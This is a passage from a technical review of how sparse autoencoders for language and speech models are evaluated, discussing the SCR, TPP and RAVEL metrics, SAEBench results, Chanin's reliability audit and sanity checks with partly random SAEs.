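A very different dictionary could get the same score. If every targeted probe fell to chance, a loss of 45 points, and the others lost 18.5 points each, the score would again be 0.265. That ablation would erase the target but seriously damage the other probes, whereas the one in the table harms the other professions little but leaves much of the target detectable. A score near zero is also ambiguous, because the ablation may have had no effect or may have ruined every probe equally. Reporting the two averages separately would avoid the problem.

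Like SCR, TPP uses fixed probes, so the target may survive even if its probe fails.

### RAVEL

Huang and colleagues (2024) built RAVEL, which tests whether an edit to a language model can change one fact about something without changing others. For example, if an edit is meant to move Paris from France to Japan, the edited model should place Paris in Japan and still give French as the language spoken there.

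In the SAE version, the researcher encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" and trains a mask that chooses which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The decoder turns the result back into an activation, and the model completes sentences about Paris. The cause score measures how often the targeted fact changes, and the isolation score how often the other facts stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two. In Chanin's runs on a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the cause score was 0.676 and the isolation score was 0.736, so the overall score was 0.706.

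RAVEL is the only one of these tests that scores the network's own output after the edit. However, the mask can copy any number of features, so a high score is evidence of modularity but not of compactness. The average score can also mislead, because an edit that did nothing would score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, which averages 0.5.

### What the scores suggested at first

Karvonen and colleagues (2024) checked whether SCR and TPP behaved sensibly. Scores rose on average as SAEs trained, and newer designs beat the original one. SCR reached about 85 percent of its final value after a tenth of the training. But when they left out the language-model judge, an SAE with random weights did fairly well on TPP. They suspected this was because about 9,000 of its features were active at once, far more than the 2,304 numbers in the activation.

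For SAEBench in 2025, Karvonen and colleagues ran SCR, TPP, RAVEL and five other tests on more than 200 SAEs. The Matryoshka design separated concepts best, although it rebuilt activations slightly less accurately than the other designs. A Matryoshka SAE consists of nested dictionaries, and each smaller one has to rebuild the activation using only its own features, which makes the SAE less likely to split broad concepts into fragments. It was also the only design whose SCR scores generally improved as the dictionary grew. But it had no SCR advantage in Pythia-160M, a smaller language model.

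The best number of features to have active at once also depended on the score. TPP and RAVEL scores were better with more than 400, but SCR scores were not. Most researchers train SAEs with 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues advised against combining the scores into one number.

### Chanin's audit

Chanin, who also co-wrote SAEBench, tested whether its scores rank SAEs reliably. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The table gives results for an SAE with about 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B. The variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score.

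| Features ablated | TPP, average | TPP, variation | SCR, average | SCR, variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 39 | 0.174 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 0.094 | 23 | 0.349 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 0.345 | 2.8 | 0.351 | 6.2 |

With 50 features, TPP varied by 23 percent on one SAE and by 18, 7 and 6 percent on three others. At 23 percent, two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by 0.083, nearly as much as the score itself, before a researcher could be confident that one was better. Ablating 50 features opened an average gap of only about 9 points between the targeted probes and the others, which suggests that most of each concept lay elsewhere in the dictionary.

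He then trained four SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them during training. With 50 or more features ablated, both TPP and SCR fell over training in all four SAEs. At 500 features, TPP fell by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens. Chanin takes this as a sign that the metrics are faulty, since training should make an SAE better. The decline need not conflict with the rising scores of 2024, because those SAEs trained for only 200 million tokens and Chanin measured the decline after the first 100 million. Scores may rise early in training and then fall.

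A falling score could also be accurate. Training can encourage feature splitting and absorption, so an SAE might separate concepts less well the longer it trains. Researchers need SAEs of known quality to judge whether the score is accurate.

Chanin used a synthetic model with 16,384 known concept directions and trained 35 SAEs on it, each with 4,096 features. He measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones, then calculated the rank correlation between this match and each benchmark score across the SAEs. A useful score should have a correlation well above zero for concepts the SAE has room for, and near zero for the rest.

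| Features ablated | SCR | TPP, concepts with room | TPP, concepts without room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 | +0.75 |
| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 | +0.71 |

TPP tracked SAE quality better on concepts that the dictionary was too small to represent. SCR worked moderately well with 10 features, but with 500 it tended to rank better SAEs lower. Even with 10 features, it ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

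One likely reason for SCR's reversal is the fixed number of ablations. A perfect dictionary may represent the unwanted concept with one feature. Ablating 500 features then also deletes 499 unrelated ones, about an eighth of the dictionary, and some of them probably carry the wanted concept. In a worse dictionary, more of the 500 would be relevant. Ablating a fixed number of features can therefore lower the scores of compact dictionaries, which the test is meant to score higher. A removal curve like the one for the letter "A" avoids this because the researcher stops when the target is gone.

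Chanin's results suggest more causes. SCR and TPP each use only two datasets, and TPP is close to zero when researchers ablate few features, so small random changes have a large relative effect. The scores also depend on how the researcher trains the probes. When Chanin raised the number of examples per training step from 16 to 64, SCR's correlation with the true quality fell from 0.79 to 0.54. A test that uses 113 datasets and tunes each probe's penalty by cross-validation varied by only 0.2 percent between runs. He recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs.

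He acknowledges that the audit has limits. All the training results come from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and the known answers come from one kind of synthetic data. On three variants of that data, SCR's correlation at 10 features ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, but each variant had only five trained SAEs, too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The audit also tests whether a score can rank SAEs, which is harder than telling whether one SAE separates two concepts at all.

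The removal tests did reasonably well on that easier question. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each feature fired at the right time but had the wrong direction. He also built an SAE with random weights and about the same number of active features.

| SAE | Probe on five features, accuracy | TPP, 10 features | SCR, 10 features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
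| Directions shuffled | 0.857 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

SCR and RAVEL scores collapsed for both broken SAEs. TPP fell too, although its score for the trained SAE was uncertain by 0.029. Shuffling the directions didn't change the probe's accuracy, because the probe uses only the feature values.

The vowel experiment has the same limitation, because its ranking and its probe also used only the feature values. Shuffling the decoder's directions would leave the count for "A" at 1,152. The count is therefore evidence about when the features fire, but not about whether their directions match anything HuBERT uses.

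### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which one part stayed random or nearly random while the rest trained as usual. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random. If a test measures what an SAE has learned, the ordinary SAEs should score much higher than these versions.

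The table gives results for SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. The second column is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduces, and the last is the overall RAVEL score.

| SAE | Variation rebuilt | Probe on one feature, accuracy | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder held near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
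| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline comparison, 0.73 against 0.72, is between the fully trained SAE and one whose decoder was held near random. Scores varied by about 0.04 to 0.05 between runs, so these two are indistinguishable. The SAEs with a completely fixed part did clearly worse.

A decoder whose directions must stay close to their random starting points can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Each feature can therefore align substantially with a real concept. Korznikov and colleagues partly answered this objection by raising the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which limits the similarity to any direction at right angles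 to about 0.31. The causal editing score then fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

Their results are less uniform than the headline finding. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs scored significantly higher on causal editing in 20 of 30 comparisons. But outside layer 12, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 and the others 0.48 to 0.52. An edit with no effect would score 0.5, so there may have been little for RAVEL to measure there.

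Chanin's random SAE scored 0.29 on RAVEL, far below any of these, but all of its weights were random. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, at least half of the SAE could adapt to the random part.

They also considered the objection that probing a single feature is an unfair test, because an SAE might represent a concept with a group of features. With probes on five features, the best partly random SAE still came within 3 to 8 percent of the fully trained one. They suggest that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will match any concept by chance. If so, finding a few features that detect a concept is weak evidence that the SAE has learned it.

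In a separate experiment with 3,200 known directions, three of four SAE designs, including the BatchTopK design that Aparin and colleagues used, recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions while reconstructing 71 percent of the variation. But the result depends on the data. On Chanin's synthetic model, the average similarity between learned and true directions was 0.56 to 0.79 for trained SAEs, including BatchTopK.

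Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. They didn't ablate features until a probe failed, so we don't know how many features they would have had to remove with a partly random SAE.

### What a count can support

The conclusion we can draw from the number of features removed depends on how much the removal damages other concepts and how strict the test for erasure is. In the table, a strict test requires that several kinds of retrained probe fail to find the target concept, and a weak test uses a fixed probe or looks for a change in the network's behaviour.

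| Features removed | Other concepts | Test for the target | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Intact | Strict | The concept is compact, and its features don't serve the other concepts tested |
| Few | Intact | Weak | These features matter to that probe or behaviour, and the concept may survive elsewhere |
| Few | Damaged | Strict | The concept is compact but shares features with others, or the concepts are correlated |
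| Few | Damaged | Weak | The edit may have caused general damage |
| Many | Intact | Strict | The concept is spread out but separate from the others tested |
| Many | Intact | Weak | Many features affect the test, or the ranking put the important ones too low |
| Many | Damaged | Strict | The features overlap, the ranking is poor, or the concepts can't be separated |
| Many | Damaged | Weak | Almost nothing, since removing enough features of any kind has this effect |

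The letter "A" is closest to the fifth row, though the unpenalised probe was unstable. The biology questions belong in the second or fourth row, depending on the strength of the clamp, which did much more than remove the features.

A result in the first row would be strong evidence for disentanglement in that dictionary, but only for the concepts tested. A strict test with one kind of probe is not enough to place a result there, because nonlinear traces of a concept can survive when every class has the same average activation. Counting features is not enough either, because two of the row's three conditions are not about the count.

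Even then, the result could come mostly from the network's activations rather than from what the SAE learned. A random baseline would help separate the two. For the letter "A", researchers could train an SAE with a frozen random encoder on the same layer of HuBERT and repeat the removals. If "A" disappeared after a similar number of features were removed, with a similar margin before the other vowels were affected, the margin would be weak evidence about the features the original SAE had learned.
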